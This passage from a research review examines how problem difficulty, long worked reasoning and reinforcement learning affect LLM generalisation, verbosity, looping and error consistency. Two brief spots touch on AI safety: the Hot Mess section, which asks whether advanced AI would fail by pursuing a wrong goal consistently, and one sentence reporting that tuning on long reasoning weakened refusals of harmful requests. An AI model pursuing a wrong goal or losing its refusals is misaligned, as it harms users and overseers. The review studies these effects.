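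Differences in model strength probably explain much of the conflict. Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters and extensive pretraining on maths, could already solve many problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could not. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5, an older 32-billion-parameter model with less maths in its pretraining, on their full set of 817 hard problems. It scored 10.0 per cent on AIME, compared with 57.1 per cent for Qwen2.5.

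The problems may also have been easier for the model than the selection rules suggest. A model that solves a problem 40 per cent of the time will fail a single attempt 60 per cent of the time, so removing the questions it solved would leave many that it can sometimes solve.

The exact scores deserve little weight. On AIME, the model trained on Muennighoff and colleagues' selected examples solved only four more problems out of 30 than the one trained on a random selection. The same Qwen model, before fine-tuning, also scored 26.7 per cent on AIME in *s1* but 16.5 per cent in *LIMO*.

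### Why medium problems won with images

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, measured difficulty by having the model they were about to train answer each question eight times. They called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise. The models took images as well as text, and one task was to name the object in a photograph.

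Training a 7-billion-parameter model on photographs of medium difficulty raised its accuracy on new photographs by 7.3 points, and training on hard ones raised it by 7.1. On artistic pictures of objects, such as drawings, training on medium photographs raised accuracy by 1.4 points, but training on hard ones lowered it by 14.1. Training on easy photographs raised accuracy by 2.1 points on the artistic pictures but only 1.0 on new photographs. In a larger training run, a mixture of easy and medium photographs gave the best average accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image.

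Training on hard examples widened the extrapolation gap here but narrowed it in iGSM when there was enough data, probably because the tests differ. Harder training data should help with extrapolation only if the test is harder in the same way. A 14-operation problem is closer to a 20-operation problem than a six-operation one is, but a confusing photograph is no closer to a drawing than a clear photograph is.

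Some hard photographs may also have had ambiguous or wrong labels. Lu and colleagues found that hard examples changed the weights more at each step, which they suggest could make a model overfit to such labels. The effect was much smaller when they trained on questions with worked solutions whose answers they had checked. In that case, keeping only the medium questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on six reasoning tests from 53.9 to 55.3 per cent.

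### Mixing difficulties

Most of these experiments trained on one level of difficulty at a time, which isolates the effect of difficulty but is not how developers usually build a dataset. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared random samples with five methods of choosing examples by difficulty, and random selection often did best. The paper's explanation is that covering the range of problems matters more than their difficulty. The best method varied by dataset but not by model. That fits poorly with the idea that the right difficulty depends on the model, unless the models tested were of similar strength.

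Including easy problems in training can help even when the goal is to solve hard ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that including simple examples substantially improved accuracy on hard ones, even when the number of difficulty levels in the training data stayed the same. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.0 per cent of level 4 MATH problems after training on the three easiest levels, compared with 24.9 per cent after training on all five. Both studies used reinforcement learning, however. Hard problems may be more useful in supervised tuning, which supplies solutions even to problems the model never solves.

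## Training on long worked reasoning, in large and small models

Developers often tune models on solutions thousands of tokens long, in which another model tries an approach, checks it and starts again when it fails. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a method that carries over to other kinds of question. One influential view is that supervised fine-tuning makes a model memorise its training problems, and that only reinforcement learning generalises. There is evidence for this view, but some of the failures blamed on supervised fine-tuning seem to come from stopping training too soon, using poor solutions or starting from a weak base model.

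### The evidence that supervised fine-tuning memorises

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks under one set of rules and testing it under another. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the rules each time. Both methods started from the same tuned model and used equal amounts of computation.

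In the text versions of the tasks, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rules from 11.5 to 15.0 per cent in the card game and from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent in navigation. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them to 3.4 and 1.3 per cent respectively. In navigation, choosing at random among the permitted turns would have scored far more than 1.3 per cent, so the model trained with supervised fine-tuning had probably kept giving compass directions. Similarly, after training on pictures of black cards, accuracy on red ones rose from 23.6 to 41.2 per cent with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7 per cent with supervised fine-tuning.

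However, reinforcement learning failed when Chu and colleagues started from the untuned model, whose long, rambling answers the reward program could not score. It also failed on a model that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning. Much of its benefit depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. Accuracy under the new card rules rose by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one.

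In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 maths problems, either by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B or by reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a maths test, from 13.0 to 52.0 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 55.7. Both methods also improved its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But supervised fine-tuning lowered its score on programming problems from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent, and its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions, from 69.2 to 42.3. Reinforcement learning raised the programming score to 40.6 and the IFEval score to 70.0.

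The supervised model had also learned patterns that did not suit other tasks. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, its wording differed from the base model's likely wording at 158 tokens, compared with 14 for the reinforcement-trained model. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

They found the same contrast in a survey of existing models, but that comparison was less fair because the models had different starting points. All six reinforcement-trained models in their detailed results started as base models, while seven of the nine supervised ones started as assistants and so had more skill at following instructions to lose. Their measure of transfer is also unstable, because it divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the gain in maths. A model tuned on short solutions scored nine times as high as the reinforcement-trained one for transfer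 to other reasoning tasks, mainly because it had improved so little at maths.

### Maths training that helped with science and code

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that such results depended on how the earlier researchers had trained their models. They noted that Chu and colleagues had used no long reasoning and that Huan and colleagues had made only one and a half passes through the data. For their own experiment, they had Qwen3-32B solve 20,480 maths problems with long reasoning, kept only the solutions with correct final answers, and trained base models on them for eight passes.

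Qwen3-14B-Base improved on other tasks as well as maths. Its AIME 2024 score (pass@1, averaged over ten attempts at each problem) rose from 14.7 to 66.0 per cent. Its score also rose from 44.1 to 63.3 on GPQA-Diamond, from 37.5 to 55.1 on LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems) and from 64.2 to 68.9 on IFEval.

Learning the answer format explains very little of the AIME gain. Ren and colleagues also trained the model on the same solutions with the exploratory reasoning removed, leaving only the final write-ups. These used the same answer format, but the model trained on them scored only 17.0 per cent.

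After a single pass through the data, the results looked much more like Huan and colleagues'. The AIME score had already risen to 44.3 per cent, but the IFEval score had fallen to 54.3 per cent. The earlier loss on HaluEval, which asks yes-or-no questions, did not reappear. Ren and colleagues' model scored 76.0 per cent, while Huan and colleagues' supervised model had scored 2.3 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. That model had probably failed to give its answers in a form that the grading program could read.

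### The dip and the recovery

Performance outside maths fell sharply before it rose. The table gives average percentages for Qwen3-14B over three training runs, and the average length of its answers to the science questions. One pass through the data took 80 weight updates. The base model's GPQA score of 41.8 comes from Ren and colleagues' detailed results; their main comparison gives 44.1.

| Updates | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA answer |
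|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | 39.1 | 40.3 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 48.3 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 55.3 | 51.7 | 48.2 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 66.0 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Huan and colleagues trained on larger batches and stopped after about 138 updates. At a similar point, Ren and colleagues' model still followed instructions less well than its base model. The two runs used different data, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the idea that Huan and colleagues stopped too soon.

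The early drop probably came more from unfinished answers than from lost knowledge. Ren and colleagues cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, so an average length of 23,300 suggests that many answers hit the limit before reaching a conclusion. In one geometry problem, the model after 40 updates derived an unmanageable equation, wrote several times that it was stuck, and continued until it hit the limit. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, solved the problem a second way, traced the difference between the two results to the mistake, and corrected it.

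Ren and colleagues therefore treat long answers as a sign of incomplete learning. This sign is imprecise because too much training can also lengthen answers. When they doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes, the AIME score peaked at 56.7 per cent and ended at 37.0, and the answers grew longer again. A developer with only one version of a model could not tell from its long answers whether it needed more training or had already had too much.

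Recovery was also incomplete for some models. Granite-4.1-8B, a base model from IBM, fell from 74.5 to 20.1 per cent on Math-500 and then rose to 92.9, but on IFEval it fell from 55.2 to 26.5 and recovered only to 42.3. InternLM2.5-20B, another base model, also ended below its starting score on IFEval. For these models, Huan and colleagues' warning about lost skill at following instructions still applies after eight passes.

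Longer training helped partly because the model saw the same solutions again. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through about 2,500 solutions with one pass through all 20,480, keeping the batch size and the number of updates the same. The model trained on the smaller, repeated set scored higher, with 61.7 per cent against 48.0 on AIME and 59.9 against 46.8 on GPQA-Diamond. Repetition might therefore also have helped Liu and colleagues' models learn from hard problems with less data. Variety still had some value, since eight passes through the full set, in larger batches, gave the best scores.

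### What the solutions have to contain

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on four sets of about 20,000 solutions. The first set had the long maths solutions, and the second had the same solutions with the reasoning removed. The third had human-written solutions to the same problems. These were usually short and sometimes skipped steps. The fourth had long solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, to make 24 from 3, 5 and 9, the player can multiply 3 by 5 and add 9.

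| Training data | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Maths, long reasoning | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Maths, reasoning removed | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Maths, short human solutions | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

Training on the short human solutions did not improve the maths score and nearly halved the programming score. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' poor quality, and researchers who used only this kind of data could easily conclude that supervised fine-tuning does not generalise. The source of the solutions may also matter. The other short solutions came from a model in the same family as the base model, so they were probably closer to text the base model was already likely to produce, and training on them would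 have changed it less.

The Countdown result is more surprising. The game requires trial and error but almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, so it cannot have taught Qwen3-14B the geometry and number theory that AIME problems need. The model must have learned that material in pretraining. Training on the game still raised its AIME score by 27 points, apparently by instilling a habit of searching, checking and backing out of dead ends. Training on solutions to programming problems raised the score further, to 60.3 per cent.

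This gives some support to the idea that tuning draws out what a base model already knows, but the change affected far more than tone or layout. It also depended on the model already having relevant knowledge. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but was much weaker at maths, and it gained less than one point on either maths test after training on Countdown.

Other findings on reasoning length are mixed. The survey by Yu and colleagues cites several studies in which longer reasoning in the training data gave better results, and one in which accuracy rose with length and then fell. In that study, the best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

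Training on long worked reasoning also weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests much more than training on the same solutions without the reasoning did.

### The same training on four sizes of model

To test the effect of model strength, Ren and colleagues trained four Qwen3 base models on the long maths solutions in the same way. Each cell gives the score before training and after 640 updates. The last row gives the average number of tokens in answers to the science questions.

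| Test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 58.9 → 56.2 | 70.8 → 86.2 | 76.8 → 90.1 | 77.8 → 95.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.7 → 5.0 | 11.0 → 30.7 | 12.0 → 47.7 | 14.7 → 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.1 → 7.0 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 14.3 → 9.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 41.8 → 63.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 22.0 → 33.7 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 61.8 → 74.4 |
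| IFEval | 35.0 → 33.7 | 49.2 → 47.7 | 54.8 → 56.6 | 64.2 → 68.9 |
| Tokens per GPQA answer | 3,800 → 28,200 | 12,700 → 18,800 | 1,200 → 14,000 | 1,000 → 9,000 |

The three larger base models scored similarly on AIME, between 11 and 15 per cent, but training on the same solutions added 20 points to the score of the smallest of the three and 51 to that of the largest. The 1.7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse on five of the six tests but gained nearly 12 points on MMLU-Pro. Ren and colleagues overlook that gain when they describe the model's gains as marginal or negative on every benchmark.

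Some of the 4-billion-parameter model's gains had little to do with long reasoning. The base model scored 14.6 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent, so it must often have given no valid answer. Training on the maths solutions without reasoning raised the score to 38.2 per cent, and training on Countdown raised it to 38.6, both as good as the result from long maths reasoning. All three training sets may mainly have taught the model to finish by choosing an option.

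The smallest model scored higher on all six tests after training on short solutions without reasoning than after training on the long versions. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 27.1 per cent after training on the short solutions and 9.4 per cent after training on the long ones. Its answers on that test averaged 1,800 tokens.

### Whether small models copy only the length

Ren and colleagues think the weaker models copied the wordiness of long reasoning without learning its method, and they support this with two pairs of answers. In a number theory problem, the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model found the correct set of candidates early on, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model checked each candidate, confirmed the result another way and answered 3. When asked about learning badminton, the small model repeated the basic rules,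 drifted into equipment and playing surfaces, and used the tennis terms "deuce" and "advantage".

They also measured how well the two models predicted the tokens of 11 long training solutions. The larger model did clearly better on 9.3 per cent of the tokens and the smaller one on 1.2 per cent. Words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait" ranked high among those that the larger model predicted much better, which suggests that the small model had not learned when to change course. This evidence is weak, because the researchers ranked the words by how often they appeared in the list, and common words would rank high even if the small model found them no harder than other words.

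The number theory example also fits a different explanation, since the small model had done most of the work correctly but failed to stop. If the answers it finished on GPQA-Diamond averaged 10,000 tokens, about 80 per cent of all its answers would have had to reach the 32,768-token limit to produce the overall average of 28,200. Its score of 9.4 per cent would then mean that nearly half of its finished answers were right. The model probably finishes easier questions sooner, so that fraction would overstate its ability, but the published score could still considerably understate what it had learned.

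Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) provide a stronger test of Ren and colleagues' account in *Through the Valley*. They trained nine assistant models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 220,000 long maths solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. With 8,000 solutions, the share of the Qwen models' answers that contained reflection, such as "double-check" or "think again", rose from under 5 per cent to about 75 per cent, while average accuracy on three maths tests fell. Gemma-3-1B lost about three quarters of its accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50 to 45 per cent. As the account predicts, the models had learned the phrases of careful reasoning before they could benefit from them.

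Luo and colleagues argue that longer answers do harm because they give errors more chances to build up. They tested this with sums of 5 to 15 operations, which need no mathematical knowledge or choice of strategy. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 8,000 solutions, its answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens and its accuracy fell by 30 per cent. If a model got each calculation right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of making no errors would fall from 90 per cent over ten calculations to 55 per cent over 60. Checking that catches errors would reduce the damage, so extra length is most harmful when a model writes "let me check" and then repeats the same mistake.

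With more training data, most models beat their original scores. Qwen2.5-14B did so with 16,000 solutions, and Qwen2.5-1.5B narrowly did so with 32,000. Ren and colleagues trained their smallest model on 20,480 solutions, so it might also have recovered with more. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model of all, scored 14 per cent before training and only 11 per cent after 220,000 solutions.

Yet even that model seems to have learned more than how to write long answers. Luo and colleagues took a version trained on 128,000 long solutions and applied reinforcement learning with about 8,000 problems. Its answers quickly became shorter, and its score rose from below the baseline to 13 per cent above it. Models not trained on the long solutions improved only slightly under the same reinforcement learning. If the solutions had taught only wordiness, they should not have made reinforcement learning more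 effective. However, models trained on only 8,000 long solutions did worse in reinforcement learning than models trained on none.

Luo and colleagues' drop differs somewhat from Ren and colleagues' dip. Ren and colleagues' large model was at its worst after about 20 updates, whereas Luo and colleagues gave every model roughly 3,000 to 4,000. They kept the update counts similar by using bigger batches for bigger datasets, so the runs with 8,000 solutions used batches of only eight. Such small batches make each update noisier, and with the learning rate unchanged, this alone may have caused some of the drop. The benefit they credit to more data may therefore come partly from larger batches.

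### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same batch size and the same 640 updates. The better of their two versions scored well below the supervised model: 19.7 per cent against 66.0 on AIME, 51.2 against 63.3 on GPQA-Diamond, and 44.0 against 55.1 on LiveCodeBench. Results on general tasks such as following instructions were mixed. Ren and colleagues do not claim that supervised fine-tuning is better in general, although these results, taken alone, would reverse the slogan.

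Their reinforcement learning run was probably far from the best possible. Huan and colleagues reached 55.7 per cent on AIME from the same base model in only 140 updates, using different maths problems and settings. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to the design of the reward and can stall if a model's attempts become too alike. Even so, Huan and colleagues' reinforcement-trained model scored 57.7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond and 40.6 on LiveCodeBench, both below Ren and colleagues' supervised model. The two groups tested their models separately, so small differences between their scores mean little, but the 14-point gap in programming is less likely to be explained by differences in testing.

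The comparison also matched the number of updates, but not the amount of computation or information. The reinforcement-trained model had to write its own attempts and learned only which ones succeeded, while the supervised model received complete solutions from a model more than twice its size. When Ren and colleagues used solutions from DeepSeek-R1 instead, the supervised model still reached 59.3 per cent on AIME. DeepSeek-R1's developers had used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, so supervised fine-tuning may have passed on methods that another model first acquired through reinforcement learning. Developers who have no stronger model to copy do not have this option.

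## Long and inconsistent answers to hard questions, and how they are measured

People use "rambling" or "incoherent" to describe at least four different faults. Some models keep writing after they have answered the question. Some repeat the same passage in a loop, like the small model that wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" until it ran out of tokens. Others pad short answers when their confidence is low. A model can also give a different answer each time it is asked the same question, even if every answer is brief and fluent.

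Instruction tuning can teach a model to stop when its answer is complete. Demonstration answers normally end with a marker that tells the program to stop generating, and the model learns where to put it. Hewitt and colleagues achieved a similar effect without training by using a handwritten rule about stopping. Tuning on ordinary answers also seems to make loops rarer, but tuning on long reasoning can bring them back. Padding may come more from preference training, which can favour longer answers. Instruction tuning also tends to make a model's repeated answers to the same question more alike, which helps only if the model is usually right.

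### Padding an uncertain answer

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, studied 14 models for what they call verbosity compensation, in which a model told to be concise gives an answer that could be shorter without losing information. They compare this to the way people hesitate when unsure.

Their questions came from five datasets, covering research papers, long documents, whole books and film scripts, web searches and general knowledge. They kept only questions whose reference answer had at most three words, told the models to use a single phrase if possible, and counted any answer of more than three tokens as padded. When asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 entries, one model replied "It is very large". Others repeated the question, listed several candidates or added details nobody had asked for.

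The table gives the average share of padded answers for seven of the models. The last column shows how much higher recall was for concise answers than for padded ones. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

| Model | Answers padded (%) | Recall gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5 | 9.3 |
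| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.7 | 13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.6 | 14.6 |

Mistral 7B's results on the five datasets average 53.6. Zhang and colleagues give the average as 74.2, which is higher than any of the five results. Their headline figure of 50.4 per cent for "GPT-4" is also misleading, because it comes from GPT-4o on the books and film scripts alone.

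Across all 14 models, recall was 12 points higher for concise answers. Extra words can raise recall but not lower it, so the measure should have favoured padded answers. But the three-token limit may have created some of the gap. All the right answers were short, so a long answer was more likely to be wrong whether or not the model was hedging. For example, if the right answer were *Jaws* and a model answered *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, the answer would count as padded and score zero, even though it contained no extra words.

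Zhang and colleagues found that uncertainty rose with the length of the answer in all four models they examined, most sharply at around three tokens. For open models, they measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the tokens it writes. For a closed model, they measured how much repeated answers differed.

They also suggest how uncertainty could produce padding. If a model is fairly sure that the answer is 16.5, the first token of that number is the most likely way to begin. If it is unsure, the probability is spread over many possible numbers, and a safe opening such as "The average" can be more likely than any one of them. The model then has to finish the sentence. They base this on one example, but the explanation is plausible. It would mean that a model can pad an answer without any training that rewards length.

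### Judges that prefer longer answers

Some training and evaluation methods do reward length, though. According to Zhang and colleagues' review of earlier work, Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that a push towards longer answers was a significant factor in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Saito and colleagues found in the same year that language models sometimes preferred the longer of two equally good answers. But another group found that GPT-4 preferred short summaries when judging faithfulness and coverage.

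If two models both give a creatinine clearance of 10.0 and one adds a paragraph about kidney disease, a model judge without an answer key may score the longer answer higher. If 10.0 is wrong, the extra paragraph may also make the error more convincing.

In 2024 Dubois and colleagues introduced a correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices. In simplified form, it predicts that the model will win a comparison with probability

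1 / (1 + e^−(q + b × d))

where q represents the model's advantage apart from length, d is how much longer its answer is and b is how strongly the judge favours length. The length-controlled score is the predicted win rate with d set to zero. If a model's answers were all one unit longer than the reference model's, b were 0.5 and the model won 62 per cent of comparisons, q would be about zero. The corrected win rate would be about 50 per cent, so length would explain the whole advantage.

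The full formula also accounts for the difficulty of each request and limits the influence of very large differences in length. But it does not distinguish useful length from padding, so it may unfairly lower the score of a model whose answers are longer because they include necessary steps. It also does not check whether an answer is right. Length may partly explain why the judge used by Raghavendra and colleagues preferred their LIMA model's answers to maths problems, but correcting for length would not have revealed that most of those answers were wrong.

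### Why reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured looping by looking for any run of 30 consecutive words or tokens that appeared at least 20 times in a response. They gave nine open reasoning models the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures.

At a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, all nine models looped. Among Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the looping rate fell from 76 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 49 per cent at 7 billion and 37 per cent at 32 billion. Harder problems usually caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B, another small reasoning model, looped in 51 per cent of responses to the hardest problems and 13 per cent of responses to the easiest.

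These rates depend on the definition of looping. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, looped in 4 per cent of responses under the strict rule and 49 per cent under a looser one, which counted ten repeats of a run of ten. When the researchers read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that needed the same expression many times.

OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on QwQ-32B's worked solutions, but it looped in 30 per cent of its responses overall, compared with 4 per cent for QwQ-32B. Imitation alone cannot explain this difference. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the small model learned its teacher's behaviour imperfectly, and they propose two ways this could lead to loops.

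One reason a student model may repeat itself more than its teacher is that the useful next step is hard to identify, while repetition is easy. Suppose the teacher takes the useful step 70 per cent of the time and restates the problem 30 per cent of the time. If the student cannot distinguish the useful step from four others, it minimizes its training loss by giving each of the five a probability of 14 per cent. Restating the problem keeps its 30 per cent, so it becomes the most likely choice. At a temperature of 0, the student will restate the problem every time, although the teacher would have moved on.

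Pipis and colleagues tested this by training a small model from scratch to find its way through a graph with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. The training examples went the right way 70 per cent of the time and returned to the start 30 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0, the model often looped between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5 per cent of cases, compared with the 20 per cent expected from picking a branch at random. When the researchers shortened the branches, which made the right one easier to learn, the loops disappeared.

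Loops can also come from much smaller errors. In another version, the training examples showed random choices among the five branches, with a restart after each wrong one. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the branches, but those it gave slightly higher probabilities tended to be the same each time it started again. At a temperature of 0 it therefore kept repeating its mistakes and succeeded 44 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent at higher temperatures. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B similarly reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times.

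Once a loop begins, each repetition makes the next more likely. Raising the temperature helps a model escape, but it doesn't teach the model which step is right. In a version of the first graph task whose training examples sometimes included wrong branches, the model still took 67 steps on average at a temperature of 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Loops are another reason to be cautious about scores measured near a temperature of 0, such as Munjal and colleagues' scores for tuned models. If any of those models reasoned at length, loops may have lowered their scores.

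Long reasoning seems more likely to cause loops than instruction tuning in general. Among ordinary assistants, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct barely looped, while reasoning models from the same families looped heavily. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did loop, though less than their reasoning counterparts. A light round of reinforcement learning made little difference to Phi-4-reasoning, which looped in 43 per cent of responses before it and 45 per cent after.

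### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied inconsistency across repeated attempts. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same tasks about 30 times and divided the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and approaches 1 if almost all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

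Take two programming models that each pass 60 per cent of a set of software tests. Model A always passes the same 60 tests out of 100 and always fails the other 40. Model B has a 60 per cent chance of passing each test on every attempt. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, a test that a model passes with probability p has an expected error of

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

where the first term on the right is bias² and the second is variance. For model A, each of the 40 failed tests has a p of 0, so all the error is bias and error-incoherence is 0. For model B, each test has a bias² of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24, so error-incoherence is 0.24/0.40, or 60 per cent. Both models fail equally often, but trying again could rescue model B and would never help model A.

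Hägele and colleagues used this version for SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a logarithmic measure, which can give very different numbers. For example, if a model answers with a single letter and is right 60 per cent of the time, the logarithmic measure counts nearly all its error as variance. They report similar trends whichever version they used.

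The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and sorted the tasks by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took. The clearest trend was that errors were consistently more incoherent on longer tasks. Because the longer tasks were also harder, the researchers then compared attempts at the same question. Errors were much more incoherent in attempts longer than that question's median than in shorter ones, although accuracy was similar.

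Model size had no such consistent effect. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest, but the second trend was noisy. Llama 3 models' errors did not become more incoherent with size, even on the hardest questions. In a separate experiment, very small models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

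Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence, as theory predicts, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves bias unchanged. Averaging four answers would cut model B's variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and its error-incoherence from 60 to 27 per cent. Averaging is less practical for a system that acts in the world, since it often cannot undo an action and try again.

### Whether variance is incoherence

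Critics objected to the word "incoherence" and to the conclusions about model size. RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that a model with almost no bias and only a little variance would count as highly incoherent, even though it hardly ever failed. The software example has the same problem. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the chance of passing, so a model that passes 99 per cent of the time scores 99 per cent. If model B's chance of passing every test rose from 60 to 90 per cent, its variance would fall from 0.24 to 0.09, but its error-incoherence would rise from 60 to 90 per cent. An increase in the share of error that comes from variance therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has become more erratic.

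RobertM also argues that the results on size tend to contradict the claim that larger models are more incoherent. Among Gemma 3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the relationship with size is complex but the relationship with length is extremely robust. He apologised for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post and defended the measure, arguing that a model with little bias is at least unlikely to pursue the same wrong goal every time.

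One of the researchers also accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, which better describes what they measured. People usually call an answer incoherent when its parts contradict each other or don't lead anywhere. But the researchers measured variance between answers, so a model that wrote the same confused answer 30 times would have none, while one that gave 30 clear, well-argued answers with different conclusions would have a lot. Hägele and colleagues now use the term "error-incoherence" in the paper and say their blog post's results are about errors rather than behaviour in general.

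The measure also combines failures with different causes. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) predicts that most of the variance on long tasks comes from models losing track of information given near the start. Repeating that information just before the model decides would test this, but the post reports no such experiment. Hägele and colleagues also did not compare the incoherence of base models with that of their tuned versions, so their results cannot show whether instruction tuning makes errors more or less consistent.

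### Difficulty, length and uncertainty

Difficult questions tend to get longer answers, but difficulty cannot fully explain the length. Zhang and colleagues tried passing a question to a stronger model whenever a weaker one padded its answer. The final answer was padded only if both models padded, so the share of padded final answers is also the share of questions that both models padded. For Mistral 7B and GPT-4o, this share was 16.2 per cent. It would have been about 15.1 per cent if the two had padded independently, and 27.6 per cent with the greatest possible overlap. Two other pairs padded the same questions about one and a half times as often as expected by chance. These results suggest that the questions had some effect, but much of the padding depended on the model.

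The evidence that length causes errors is mixed. Luo and colleagues' small models became less accurate at sums as their answers grew, and a model that loops until it reaches its token limit never gives an answer. But Hägele and colleagues found similar accuracy in longer and shorter attempts at the same question. When they used developers' settings to let models reason for longer, accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone made answers worse, accuracy should have fallen.

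*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that longer attempts might be less consistent because a long argument, regardless of the model, can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can. Another possibility is that a model reasons for longer on the attempts where it is less sure. The researchers did not control how long each attempt was, so splitting attempts by length cannot separate these explanations.

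Uncertainty about what to write next explains more of the findings. It accounts for padding if no answer stands out, loops if no useful step does, and varied answers if several conclusions seem about equally likely. The most direct evidence comes from Pipis and colleagues, who cut off one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's answers just before its final loop and had both the small model and its teacher continue from the same text. At a temperature of 0.7, a model judge found a key insight in one of the small model's 50 continuations and in 34 of the teacher's. The problem and the length of the answer so far were identical, so the difference came from how well each model identified a useful step.

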